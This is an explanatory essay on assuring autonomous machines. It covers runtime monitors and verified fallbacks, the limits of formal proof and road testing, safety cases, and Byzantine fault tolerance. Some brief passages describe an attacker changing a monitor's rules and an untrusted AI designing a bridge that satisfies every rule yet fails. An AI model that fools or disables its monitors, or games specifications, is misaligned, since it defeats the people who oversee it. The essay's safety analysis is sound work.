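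The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. Popular Science reports two of the cases, about six months apart, in which a pilot lost consciousness over Nevada and the software took over in time to prevent a crash. The US Navy now plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

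Before the system entered service, its developers recorded no failures in 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those tests resembled real emergencies, they suggest with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 pull-ups.

This is good evidence that a monitor and a fallback can rescue an aircraft from a controller that has stopped working. It is weaker evidence for the value of proof, since the record consists of flight tests and saves in service rather than theorems. A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The task suits a monitor unusually well, because the ground stays where the map shows it, the system needs no camera to recognise it, and there is usually free air above. The pilot can also override the system, but an autonomous aircraft's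 untrusted controller must not be able to.

### Vehicles with foundation models

Foundation models are large neural networks trained on broad data, such as the models behind chatbots. Some developers now use them in vehicles to interpret scenes and plan routes. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) think that proving such general-purpose models safe is a remote prospect. They argue that deployment should not depend on such a proof where a vehicle can be made safe by other means, and they put a Simplex layer around the whole chain from perception to control.

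In their design, the foundation model helps build a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their positions and the relations between them. Other software plans from this record, which the monitor checks, and the foundation model never controls the vehicle directly. Each interface has a contract that states the conditions under which a component should work and what its output should satisfy. A perception component, for example, has to report the uncertainty in its output and return "unknown" when its operating conditions no longer hold.

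The monitor uses this information in two ways. If an action would break a safety constraint, a shield blocks or alters it. If the assumptions behind the learned controller have failed, or uncertainty has grown too large, a verified controller takes over and brakes, hovers, aborts a landing or limits the vehicle's speed. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. Developers can make the learned controller as capable as possible, but its authority over the vehicle depends on conditions the monitor can check.

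Some of those conditions involve numbers that no proof can supply. For example, engineers have to find the level of uncertainty that should trigger a switch by testing, and Zheng and colleagues say that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee. They also accept that some proved properties cannot be checked at runtime, because the properties concern hidden states or future events, or take too long to evaluate. RusTReach, one of the systems they cite, combines a learned navigation policy with reachability analysis fast enough to run while the vehicle moves. But the full design that Zheng and colleagues propose is a research agenda, and they report no trial of it on a vehicle.

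They also identify perception as its weakest point. If perception leaves a pedestrian out of the symbolic world model, the vehicle can hit the pedestrian even if everything downstream works correctly.

### When the fallback is the danger

The induction assumed a fallback that is safe from every recoverable state. A collision in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how hard it can be to find one. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response to the incident contributed to this.

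Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car that blocks a lane endangers others, but in this case it caused further injury. Nobody had claimed a Simplex proof for the taxi, but a proof that modelled only the car's position, its speed and the obstacles around it would have classed the manoeuvre as safe. Whether a fallback is safe can depend on facts that its designers never thought to include in the model.

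Staying put is not always safe either. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency services in San Francisco, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

Switching to the fallback can cause harm even when the fallback works as intended. At 24.5 m, the monitor blocks the network's request to accelerate and the car brakes at 6 m/s². One cycle later, the car is travelling at 13.2 m/s with 20.27 m left, and it needs only 19.92 m to accelerate safely. If the network repeats its request, the monitor allows it, then blocks the next one. The car alternates between hard braking and acceleration, which could cause a vehicle behind to hit it. The theorem still holds because the model doesn't include that vehicle. A designer can prevent the alternation by delaying the return of control to the network, but then the car spends longer under the less capable fallback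 controller.

In *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks*, Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023) include this risk in a probabilistic model of a vehicle's safety. In their model, a false alarm can lead to an accident because a car that slows for no visible reason may surprise nearby drivers. They note that designers often make monitors conservative and accept more false alarms as a result. They also treat the monitor as a target, since an attacker who changes its rules removes the protection that justified using an unproved controller.

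### Guards, diversity and defence in depth

Bloomfield and Rushby call runtime monitors guards, and judge them by how they get information about the world. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have a guard without learned components, because conventional navigation and guidance systems can report its position and turn it back. The F-16 system is similar. A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians, which usually come from learned perception. Engineers may then prove that the guard's logic is correct, but they cannot guarantee that its inputs are accurate. Several proposed guards, including one that enforces the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (a formal account of safe driving), use the same perception data as the main system, so they miss any pedestrian that it misses.

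Sometimes designers can change the task to suit the guard. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own closed track does not need sophisticated perception to be safe. Where that is impossible, a simple emergency-braking system with conventional sensing could act as the guard, but it would cover only some of the dangers. One US government study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. The American Automobile Association found that current emergency-braking systems help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

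Another way to improve perception is to combine diverse systems. If two separately developed systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this calculation as a basis for strong assurance, because no feasible test can establish that the failures are independent, and some situations are hard for every system. They doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as in the Cruise collision. Combining the outputs of different sensors can also introduce errors. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona first detected a woman walking her bicycle 5.6 seconds before it killed her, but its sensors kept changing their classification of her, so it never correctly predicted her path.

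They therefore use diversity for a more limited purpose, within a layered defence modelled on nuclear power stations. In a station, one system runs the plant efficiently, a second intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds those limits. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target. The other two keep shutdowns rare, because each one is expensive and disruptive.

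A car built this way would have a main AI system, a different AI system used only for safety, and a conventional emergency backup. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup would detect only an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. The safety system would also treat the object as an unidentified obstruction, but early enough to change lanes. Modest confidence in the safety system is enough, because it needs to be right only often enough to keep emergency stops tolerably rare.

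This arrangement reduces the harm from unnecessary switching, but the safety proof still rests entirely on the backup, which has to detect danger without learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such a system can form only a crude picture of a street. They suggest giving a car several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions: perhaps radar with emergency braking for dense traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. Another component, which would also need strong assurance, would recognise the current conditions and choose between the backups. They think this task may be simple enough for conventional software. None of the backups they describe would have helped the pedestrian once she was under the Cruise taxi, because they all look ahead for obstacles, and the car needed to detect a person beneath it before moving off.

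## The case that proof cannot carry the main load

Sceptics of formal verification expect oversights like the one in the Cruise collision wherever a machine operates in an open environment. They accept that proof can settle many questions about software, but doubt it can be the main reason to trust a whole autonomous machine. They have several separate arguments for this, some much stronger than others.

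### A theorem about a model

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported it as a large Soviet missile attack. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) opens *The Limits of Correctness* with this case. Programmers base software on a model of the world, and the model at Thule left out the moon. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification, but people base the specification on the same model, so the Thule software could have been proved correct and still raised the alarm. Smith concludes that no proof can establish that the model fits the world.

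James Fetzer (1988), also a philosopher, argues in *Program Verification* that mathematics cannot prove what a running program will do. Theorems apply to algorithms, which are abstract objects. A program running on a computer is a physical process, so a claim about what it will do is a prediction about causes and effects, which experience can support. For example, no theorem of arithmetic guarantees that an overheated chip will add correctly.

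Both arguments are sound, but they apply to every use of mathematics in engineering. A calculation that a bridge will bear a load is also about a model of the bridge. Its practical value depends on how closely the model fits, and models vary greatly in this respect. Chip makers work hard to build circuits that behave like ones and zeros, but nobody builds roads to behave like the equations in a car's safety proof.

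Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, add that in practice a model can become as hard to analyse as the object itself as it gains detail. Over-approximation avoids the need for exact detail, but someone still has to know which quantities to bound.

### Surroundings that nobody can list

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, treats control as a game to explain why the environment matters so much. The environment is a set of states linked by actions, some chosen by the machine and others outside its control, such as another driver's turn. A safe plan keeps the machine within a group of states that contains no bad state and that no uncontrollable action can make it leave. If the environment has finitely many states, an algorithm can compute every such plan. A thermostat needs only two modes. A chess robot faces far more positions, but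 the rules never change. A self-driving car shares the road with a changing number of other road users, under traffic rules that Sifakis calls dynamic and hard to formalise.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, argue that developers of future autonomous systems will be unable to predict the conditions those systems meet, because developers do not control the surroundings, new kinds of objects and events keep appearing, and conditions combine. The number of combinations grows fastest. A list of 100 unusual conditions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Even for a valet-parking robot, it is unclear whether it would notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath, or what it should do if someone runs after it shouting.

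A supporter of proof can answer part of this. The theorem about the stopping car does not depend on what the obstacle is, so it covers a child, a pet or an object nobody has invented yet, provided the car detects it. A proof does not need to list the possible conditions when the same response is right for all of them.

That answer fails when the right response depends on the situation. Harel and colleagues give the example of a passenger who urgently asks to get out where there is no safe place to stop. Developers can foresee and describe this case, but it is unclear what they should tell the car to do. Other conditions are hard even to describe in existing specification languages. The three researchers think many of these problems would remain even if machine learning worked perfectly or engineers did not use it at all.

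Their argument also applies to testing as an alternative to proof, because a tester has to know which behaviour counts as a pass. Harel and colleagues accept this, and they want better languages for describing the world, better simulation, and ways to combine learned components with explicit models.

### Whether known physics supplies the model

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the sciences cannot yet provide the models it needs. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a prover could derive what a drone or a virus will do. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting state of everything relevant, including people.

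Supporters reply that the rules do exist. *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) argues that the Standard Model of particle physics, combined with general relativity, underlies everything in ordinary experience. The Standard Model has held up in experiments at particle energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve fewer than ten. Engineering models of fluids, metals and circuits are approximations to this underlying theory, so in principle someone could justify each from the level below.

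The critics answer that a true theory can be useless for calculation. Nobody derives the freezing of water under pressure from particle physics alone. Engineers use different simplifications for an optical fibre and a lubricated bearing, and they take many of the numbers from experiments. This is compatible with Carroll's claim, which is only that everyday phenomena will not force changes to the underlying theory. For machines, the critics have the stronger argument, because a verifier needs the simplified model and a limit on its error, and the underlying theory rarely supplies that limit.

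Supporters' stronger reply is that a proof does not have to predict everything. The total energy of a frictionless mass on a spring never changes, so we can limit how far the mass will ever move from its rest position without calculating its path. The invariant for the stopping car works the same way. Critics doubt that large neural networks or people have such regularities. Supporters largely concede this for detailed behaviour and would instead restrict what a network can do.

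They also use bridges as an example. Engineers have design rules and tables of material strengths, bridges built to them rarely fall down, and software could check a proof that a new design follows the rules. But those rules come from designers who wanted their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails. If an untrusted AI system designs the bridge, a proof that it followed the rules assures safety only to the extent that the rules exclude such designs.

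In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, causing it to collapse. The accident raises the question of how detailed a model should be. Proving that a ship's power supply keeps running is trivial on an ordinary circuit diagram, where the supply never fails, and impossible at the level of atoms. Engineers have to work between these levels and decide which failures to include, and they cannot derive that choice from a theorem. Supporters of formal verification accept that physical failures will happen. They would prove limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they cause, and keep trustworthy records of how each part was made and maintained. Those records matter because a proof about a design does not establish that the actual ship matches it.

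### Harmless to everything else

The missing models matter most in biology. Thornburg and colleagues simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium stripped down to its essential genes (*Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, 2022). A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells. Critics therefore see no prospect of using simulation to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people.

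Supporters answer that they never proposed such a simulation. They would build DNA synthesisers that provably make only sequences a responsible body has signed with a cryptographic key. This is much easier to prove, because the theorem concerns locks and signatures. But it would show only that the machine makes only signed sequences, and the biologists who sign them would still have to judge which are harmless.

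The same difficulty arises in software, even though every part of the environment is in principle known. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests across the internet, and one harmless-looking sequence of them triggers an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the program's developer would need a specification of every system the program might reach, including bugs nobody has found. The developer could instead prove that the program affects nothing outside itself, but such a program would be useless.

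Supporters would instead require proofs about the systems that receive requests. They want each database to come with a proof that no sequence of requests can break it, so that nobody has to prove the senders harmless. This works for systems that people can redesign, but a human body or an electorate cannot be rebuilt to a specification, so the critics' objection still applies to those. During the argument, supporters narrow their aim from machines that provably do no harm to machines that provably obey stated limits.

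### Where verified software failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes that already had proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data, so the service survives if one crashes. Keeping the copies consistent is notoriously hard, and each system had a machine-checked proof that it did so.

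The team read the code and specifications, and wrote a tool that makes the network and file system misbehave in ways the operating system permits, for example by duplicating messages or interrupting writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its saved data before safely writing the replacement, so a crash between the two steps lost everything in it |
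| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in the tools could make an incorrect program pass |
| Specifications | 2 | A check meant to test one value tested another, so it could never fail |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the linking code could make a server crash or stop responding. One crash, however, occurred in code generated from a verified program. A function used up its working memory, which the proof did not cover, when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up.

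One of the specification bugs is open to dispute. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against executing the same request twice, and the changed program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification did not require this protection. Either way, an engineer who assumed that the proof covered repeated requests would have been wrong.

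More than eight months of searching revealed no mistakes in how any of the systems implemented its protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent. Mature systems without proofs had many such bugs.

The earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), found a similar pattern in compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The researchers wrote a program, Csmith, that generates random programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

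Testing with Csmith found six wrong-code errors in CompCert, the verified compiler. All six were in the part that reads and simplifies the source code, which had no proof at the time. One made a comparison involving −1 come out false when it should have been true. The tests also showed that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor cannot represent, though the next tool in the chain rejected it. After CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to more of the unverified part, Csmith could no longer find any wrong code.

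Together, the studies suggest that proof removes errors from the part it covers, and that most of the remaining errors occur where that part relies on something else. They also suggest that testers should look there. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit aimed mainly at these points, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are a small sample, and neither study establishes that proof was the best use of the developers' time. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones asks which technique yields the most reliable software for the same resources, a question that a comparison with ordinary software does not answer. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that there is still considerable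 disagreement about whether building systems with machine-checked proofs is practical.

The results also apply unevenly to machines that move. The edges of the three distributed systems were a few hundred lines of code each, and they connected to an operating system with published rules. An autonomous car's edges include its cameras, its tyres and other people's behaviour, for which nobody has published rules. If errors collect at the edges, a car has many more places where they can occur.

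### What testing can establish

Critics who doubt that proof is enough usually favour testing, simulation and operating experience. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) calls simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate a complete autonomous system. Evidence from all three sources also has severe limits, as simple statistics show.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they kill fewer people than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Let $p$ be the chance of a death in any one mile and $n$ the number of miles. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving them all without a death is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, a record without deaths must have had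 at most a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed, without a death, to show that its fatality rate is below that of human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

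Commercial fleets are now large enough to cover such distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure. Injuries are more common, so it takes fewer miles to compare injury rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by a team at Waymo, found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than it estimated for human drivers in the same areas. This is direct evidence about a real machine on real roads, which no theorem provides. It applies to the streets and weather in which those cars drove, and the estimated benefit depends on how well the human benchmark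 accounts for unreported crashes.

Aviation sets much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same formula, demonstrating this rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years with a thousand machines running continuously. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Butler and Finelli rejected the shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of several programs.

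Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, asks for failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour in safety-critical tasks and considers this impossible at present with AI components. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so his target is about 27 times stricter, and it also covers failures that kill nobody. A fleet of 100,000 cars could accumulate the 300 million hours needed to test for that rate in about four months of continuous driving, but the public would be sharing the road with the cars before their safety was established.

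Simulation can cover billions of miles without endangering anyone, but it depends on a model just as a proof does. Gleirscher and colleagues describe robot controllers that worked in simulation and failed on real hardware because the model was too simple. A simulator can show how a car responds to a rare event, such as the Cruise collision, only if it includes that event. Sifakis and Harel concede that testers have no adequate measure of how much of an autonomous system's behaviour they have covered. Smith's objection therefore applies to simulation as much as to proof, and simulation also examines only the cases that somebody runs.

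### Safety cases, and software that keeps changing

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, many safety engineers combine several kinds in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For the car, the main claim might be that it avoids collisions on certain roads in dry weather. The stopping theorem would support one part of the argument. Brake tests and measurements of the road surface would support the theorem's assumption that the car slows at 6 m/s² or more, while trials with real pedestrians would show how often the car's sensors miss one. Engineers could then check the whole argument against the crash record.

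The weak point in a safety case is the judgement that its separate pieces of evidence together show the system is safe. Gleirscher and colleagues describe safety cases as laborious to create and complicated to maintain, and suggest that computers should check parts of the argument. They also report that there is little strong evidence that formal methods are valuable in practice. But much other safety research also lacks strong evidence. In one conference series, about 86% of the papers gave too little guidance for others to reproduce their results.

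Maintenance is a serious problem because the software keeps changing. Sifakis and Harel point out that developers of autonomous vehicles update critical software over the air, contrary to standard engineering practice. The calculation of 275 million miles assumes that one unchanging system drove them all. If a fleet covers 10 million miles a month and receives a new version every month, then even with no deaths, the miles driven by one version show only that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

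Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about the new version if engineers can show that the update affects only a small part of the software. This is difficult for a neural network, because retraining it to recognise one kind of object can change how it responds to others. Developers can replay recorded journeys to look for new mistakes, but the recordings contain only situations that earlier versions encountered.

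A proof also stops applying when the code it covers changes, though a computer can recheck it and identify the steps that no longer hold. A theorem about a runtime monitor still applies even if developers retrain the monitored network every week, unless the monitor relies on that network for perception.

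## Modelling how the machine's own parts fail

The failure model that a proof needs is easiest to write for the machine's own parts, because engineers can choose them, test them until they break, and install spares. Engineers don't have this control over pedestrians or the weather.

A failure model must be broad enough to be true, simple enough to analyse, and restrictive enough that engineers can build a design that is safe under it. Meeting all three demands is harder than meeting two. A model in which every part may do anything at any moment covers all real failures and is easy to analyse, but no car is safe under it because all the brakes may fail at once. A model in which nothing fails is just as easy to analyse and permits any number of designs, but it is false. A model that includes every crack and loose connection in every circuit might be true and still permit a working car, but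 it would be too complex to compute with. Engineers therefore restrict what a failed part may do, how many parts may fail together, or both.

### Classes of failure

Suppose one computer in a car measures the distance to an obstacle and reports it to several others. Its possible failures can be grouped into increasingly broad classes.

| Class | What the failed computer may do |
|---|---|
| Crash | Stop, and send nothing more |
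| Omission | Skip some reports and send the rest correctly |
| Timing | Send correct reports too early or too late |
| Wrong value | Send the same incorrect distance to every receiver |
| Byzantine | Anything, including 30 m to one receiver and 60 m to another |

*The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) orders the classes by inclusion, so that each contains the ones above it. A crash is an omission that never ends, and an omitted report is one that arrives infinitely late. The wrong-value class contains timing failures because arrival time counts as part of the result. The Byzantine class is the broadest because it includes anything a failed computer could do. A proof that allows for Byzantine failures therefore covers the other four classes.

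Tolerating a broader class of faults takes more computers. If computers fail only by crashing, $f + 1$ of them can survive $f$ failures, because any computer still running is correct. If faulty computers can send wrong values, the correct ones have to outvote them, which takes $2f + 1$. If faulty computers can send different values to different receivers, the receivers may get different results from the same vote, and agreement takes $3f + 1$.

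### Why agreement takes 3f + 1 computers

The problem arose in the 1970s during the design of SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. Its designers needed to keep several clocks synchronised, and they could ignore a type of misbehaviour only if they could prove it was sufficiently improbable. They could not prove this for a faulty clock, so they assumed nothing about how one would behave, and found that they needed three working clocks to mask one faulty one. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the broader problem as a story about generals who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors.

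A solution must ensure that all healthy receivers act on the same order and that, if the sender is healthy, they act on the order it sent.

In a group of three computers, one may be faulty. Computer A sends "brake" or "continue" to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. If B receives "brake" from A but C reports "continue", either A is healthy and C is misreporting its order, or A is faulty and sent two different orders. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. It must brake if A is healthy, so it must also brake if A is faulty. But when A is faulty, C has received "continue" from A and a report of "brake" from B, so by the same reasoning it must continue. The two healthy computers then act on different orders. Further messages do not help if the faulty computer's messages stay consistent with the other case.

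Lamport and his co-authors warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results. They cite earlier work for a rigorous proof.

The result for three computers extends to any number of failures. If some method let $3f$ computers tolerate $f$ failures, three computers could use it by each simulating $f$ of them. A failure of one of the three would corrupt at most $f$ simulated computers, which the method tolerates. Three computers could then tolerate one failure, which is impossible.

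Four computers are enough to tolerate one faulty computer. A sends its order to B, C and D, each of them relays what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it holds. If D is faulty, B still has the correct order from both A and C, which is a majority. If A is faulty and sends three different values, B, C and D relay them correctly, so all three hold the same set of values, apply the same rule and reach the same decision. Tolerating $f$ failures takes $f + 1$ rounds of messages. The bound of $3f + 1$ computers also applies when they need only agree approximately, so agreeing on a measured distance takes as many computers as agreeing on whether to brake.

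This model is broad only in what failed computers can do. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that receivers know who sent each message and can detect a missing one, and that no more than $f$ computers fail. Signatures remove the need for $3f + 1$ computers, but only on the further assumption that a faulty computer cannot forge them. Barborak and colleagues cite a 1985 proof that no method can guarantee agreement if the computers have no form of synchronisation and even one of them may crash.

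### Assumption coverage

Since the Byzantine model costs so much equipment, an engineer may prefer a narrower one that is nearly always true. David Powell, a French dependability researcher, proposed a way to compare the two in 1992. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, writes the probability that a real system behaves correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{correct} \mid X)\,P(X) + \varepsilon$$

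Here $X$ means that the assumptions hold, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the system behaves correctly even though they do not. A proof can raise the first factor to 1, but it cannot change $P(X)$. $P(X)$ therefore limits the reliability that anyone can claim without counting on $\varepsilon$.

The important number for a failure model is its assumption coverage $c$, the probability that a failure, when it occurs, is of a kind the model allows. A model that allows every failure a narrower model does, and others besides, has coverage at least as high. Powell points out that the broader model can still produce a less reliable system, because it requires more units and each of them can fail.

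Suppose that each unit fails during a trip with probability $p = 10^{-4}$, independently of the others. Three units vote, on the assumption that a failed unit sends the same wrong value to everyone. The system can fail in two ways. One of the three units may fail outside the model, with a probability of about $3p(1-c)$. Or two units may fail on the same trip, which can happen to three different pairs, with a probability of about $3p^2$. Together:

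$$P_3 \approx 3p(1-c) + 3p^2$$

With a coverage of 99%, this is 3 × 10⁻⁶ + 3 × 10⁻⁸ = 3.03 × 10⁻⁶. So the 1% of unit failures that the model leaves out cause 99% of the system's failures.

Four units designed for Byzantine failures have full coverage, since the model leaves out nothing that a single unit can do. They fail only if two units fail on the same trip. Four units form six pairs, so

$$P_4 \approx 6p^2 = 6 \times 10^{-8}$$

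which is about fifty times better. The three-unit system wins only if $3p(1-c) + 3p^2 < 6p^2$, or $1-c < p$. In this example, fewer than one failure in 10,000 may fall outside the narrow model. Better hardware makes this condition stricter, because a smaller $p$ leaves less room for uncovered failures.

Powell compares two units that are supposed only to crash with four that may fail arbitrarily. Each unit fails on average once in five years and a mission lasts ten hours, so the probability $p$ that a unit fails during a mission is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. With these figures, the pair is more reliable than the four only if coverage, the share of failures that really are crashes, is at least 99.94%. Adding a third crash-only unit to the pair makes it less reliable unless coverage exceeds about 99.98%, because the third unit may also fail in some way other than crashing.

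Evidence for such figures is hard to obtain. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell estimates that a designer halfway through a career has under 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. Designers who call a failure impossible mean that they have not seen it in that time. By the statistical rule used for road deaths, 5,000 hours without a failure show only that it occurs less often than about once in 1,700 hours. Safety-critical systems usually have to fail less often than once in ten million to a billion hours.

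Engineers can also inject faults into a system to estimate how often it copes with them, as Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) do in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*. This estimate differs from assumption coverage, which depends on how often real failures resemble the injected ones.

One experiment produced largely random faults by exposing a communication chip to heavy ions, which flipped bits in its memory. The chip was an early implementation of TTP/C, a data network for cars and aircraft. NASA's *Test Stories*, a page that Driscoll edited, reports that Byzantine faults caused several system failures in many thousands of runs. Most often, damaged timing registers made the chip transmit slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message that chips with slower clocks rejected, and a mechanism for maintaining agreement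 then stopped the two groups from communicating. Later versions of the chip have additional protection against flipped bits. The experiment shows that ordinary hardware damage can produce Byzantine behaviour without an attacker, but not how often this happens in service, because the radiation was deliberate.

### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation for four units also assumed that they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together for one reason, such as a lost power supply or a bug in software they all run.

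If 1% of failures are of this kind and disable every unit, they add about 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ to the probability that the system fails. The four-unit system's failure probability rises nearly eighteenfold, from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.06 × 10⁻⁶, and its advantage over three units shrinks from a factor of fifty to less than four. Three more units would let the system tolerate two Byzantine failures. If failures were independent, the seven-unit system would fail with probability $35p^3$, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the shared causes keep the probability at about 10⁻⁶.

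The Byzantine model does not help here because a common-cause failure exceeds its limit on the number of failed units. The model would cover any behaviour by a single unit if the others were healthy.

Engineers try to prevent shared causes of failure by giving each unit its own power supply and location, but they have to think of each cause first. Driscoll describes a military system with three redundant trays of electronics inside one bullet-proof enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and sharp pieces of its plastic casing went through the other two trays and disabled them. *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, reports that all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei, which disabled the spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers. The aircraft stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway.

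### Searching for dangerous combinations

Engineers can build hardware that makes a narrower failure model more accurate, instead of adopting the broadest one. GUARDS, a design Powell describes for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, allows for Byzantine failures when it has four units. When it has only two, it assumes that units fail by crashing, and relies on each unit to check itself.

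A self-checking pair is a common design that is meant to turn a wrong value into a clean stop, which the rest of the system can handle easily. A distributor sends the same input to two controllers, and a checker compares their outputs. If the outputs match, one goes to the actuator. If they differ, the checker signals a failure.

Rushby (2010), in *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, used a model checker to find out when this works. His model lets the distributor and both controllers fail in any cycle, but assumes for simplicity that the checker does not. It also contains an imaginary ideal controller that never fails. The model checker searches for a run in which the pair signals no failure but its output differs from the ideal one. Whenever it found such a run, Rushby ruled out that combination of failures and searched again. He found four combinations:

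1. Both controllers fail and produce the same wrong output.
2. The distributor sends one controller a wrong input, and the other controller fails in a way that produces a matching output.
3. The distributor sends the healthy controllers different inputs, which happen to lead to the same output.
4. The distributor sends both controllers the same wrong input.

The model checker then proved that the pair works as intended if none of these occurs. The first two combinations need two failures at once, and the third disappears if the checker also compares the inputs. The same wrong input to both controllers deserves the most attention, because it takes only one failure and comparing the controllers cannot reveal it.

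The third combination would be easy to miss. The search found it because Rushby left the controllers' calculation unspecified in the model. If he had used a simple formula, such as adding one to the input, different inputs could never have produced the same output, and the search would not have found the problem.

This is an example of model-based safety analysis. Engineers model the healthy system, add the ways each component can fail, and have a program search for violations of the specification. A violation usually involves more failures than it needs, so the program removes those that make no difference. The remaining combination is called a minimal cut set. The program excludes it and repeats the search until no violation is left. For the four Byzantine units with independent failures, the minimal cut sets would be the six pairs behind the figure of $6p^2$. Engineers look first for single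 failures that cause a violation, because at $p = 10^{-4}$ a particular single failure is 10,000 times more likely than a particular pair.

The size of the search depends on how many failures the model allows at once. Thirty components that can each fail in five ways have about 2 × 10²³ combinations of healthy and failed states. If at most two components may fail together, there are only 11,026. Limiting simultaneous failures therefore makes the analysis tractable, but a shared cause can make more components fail together than the limit allows.

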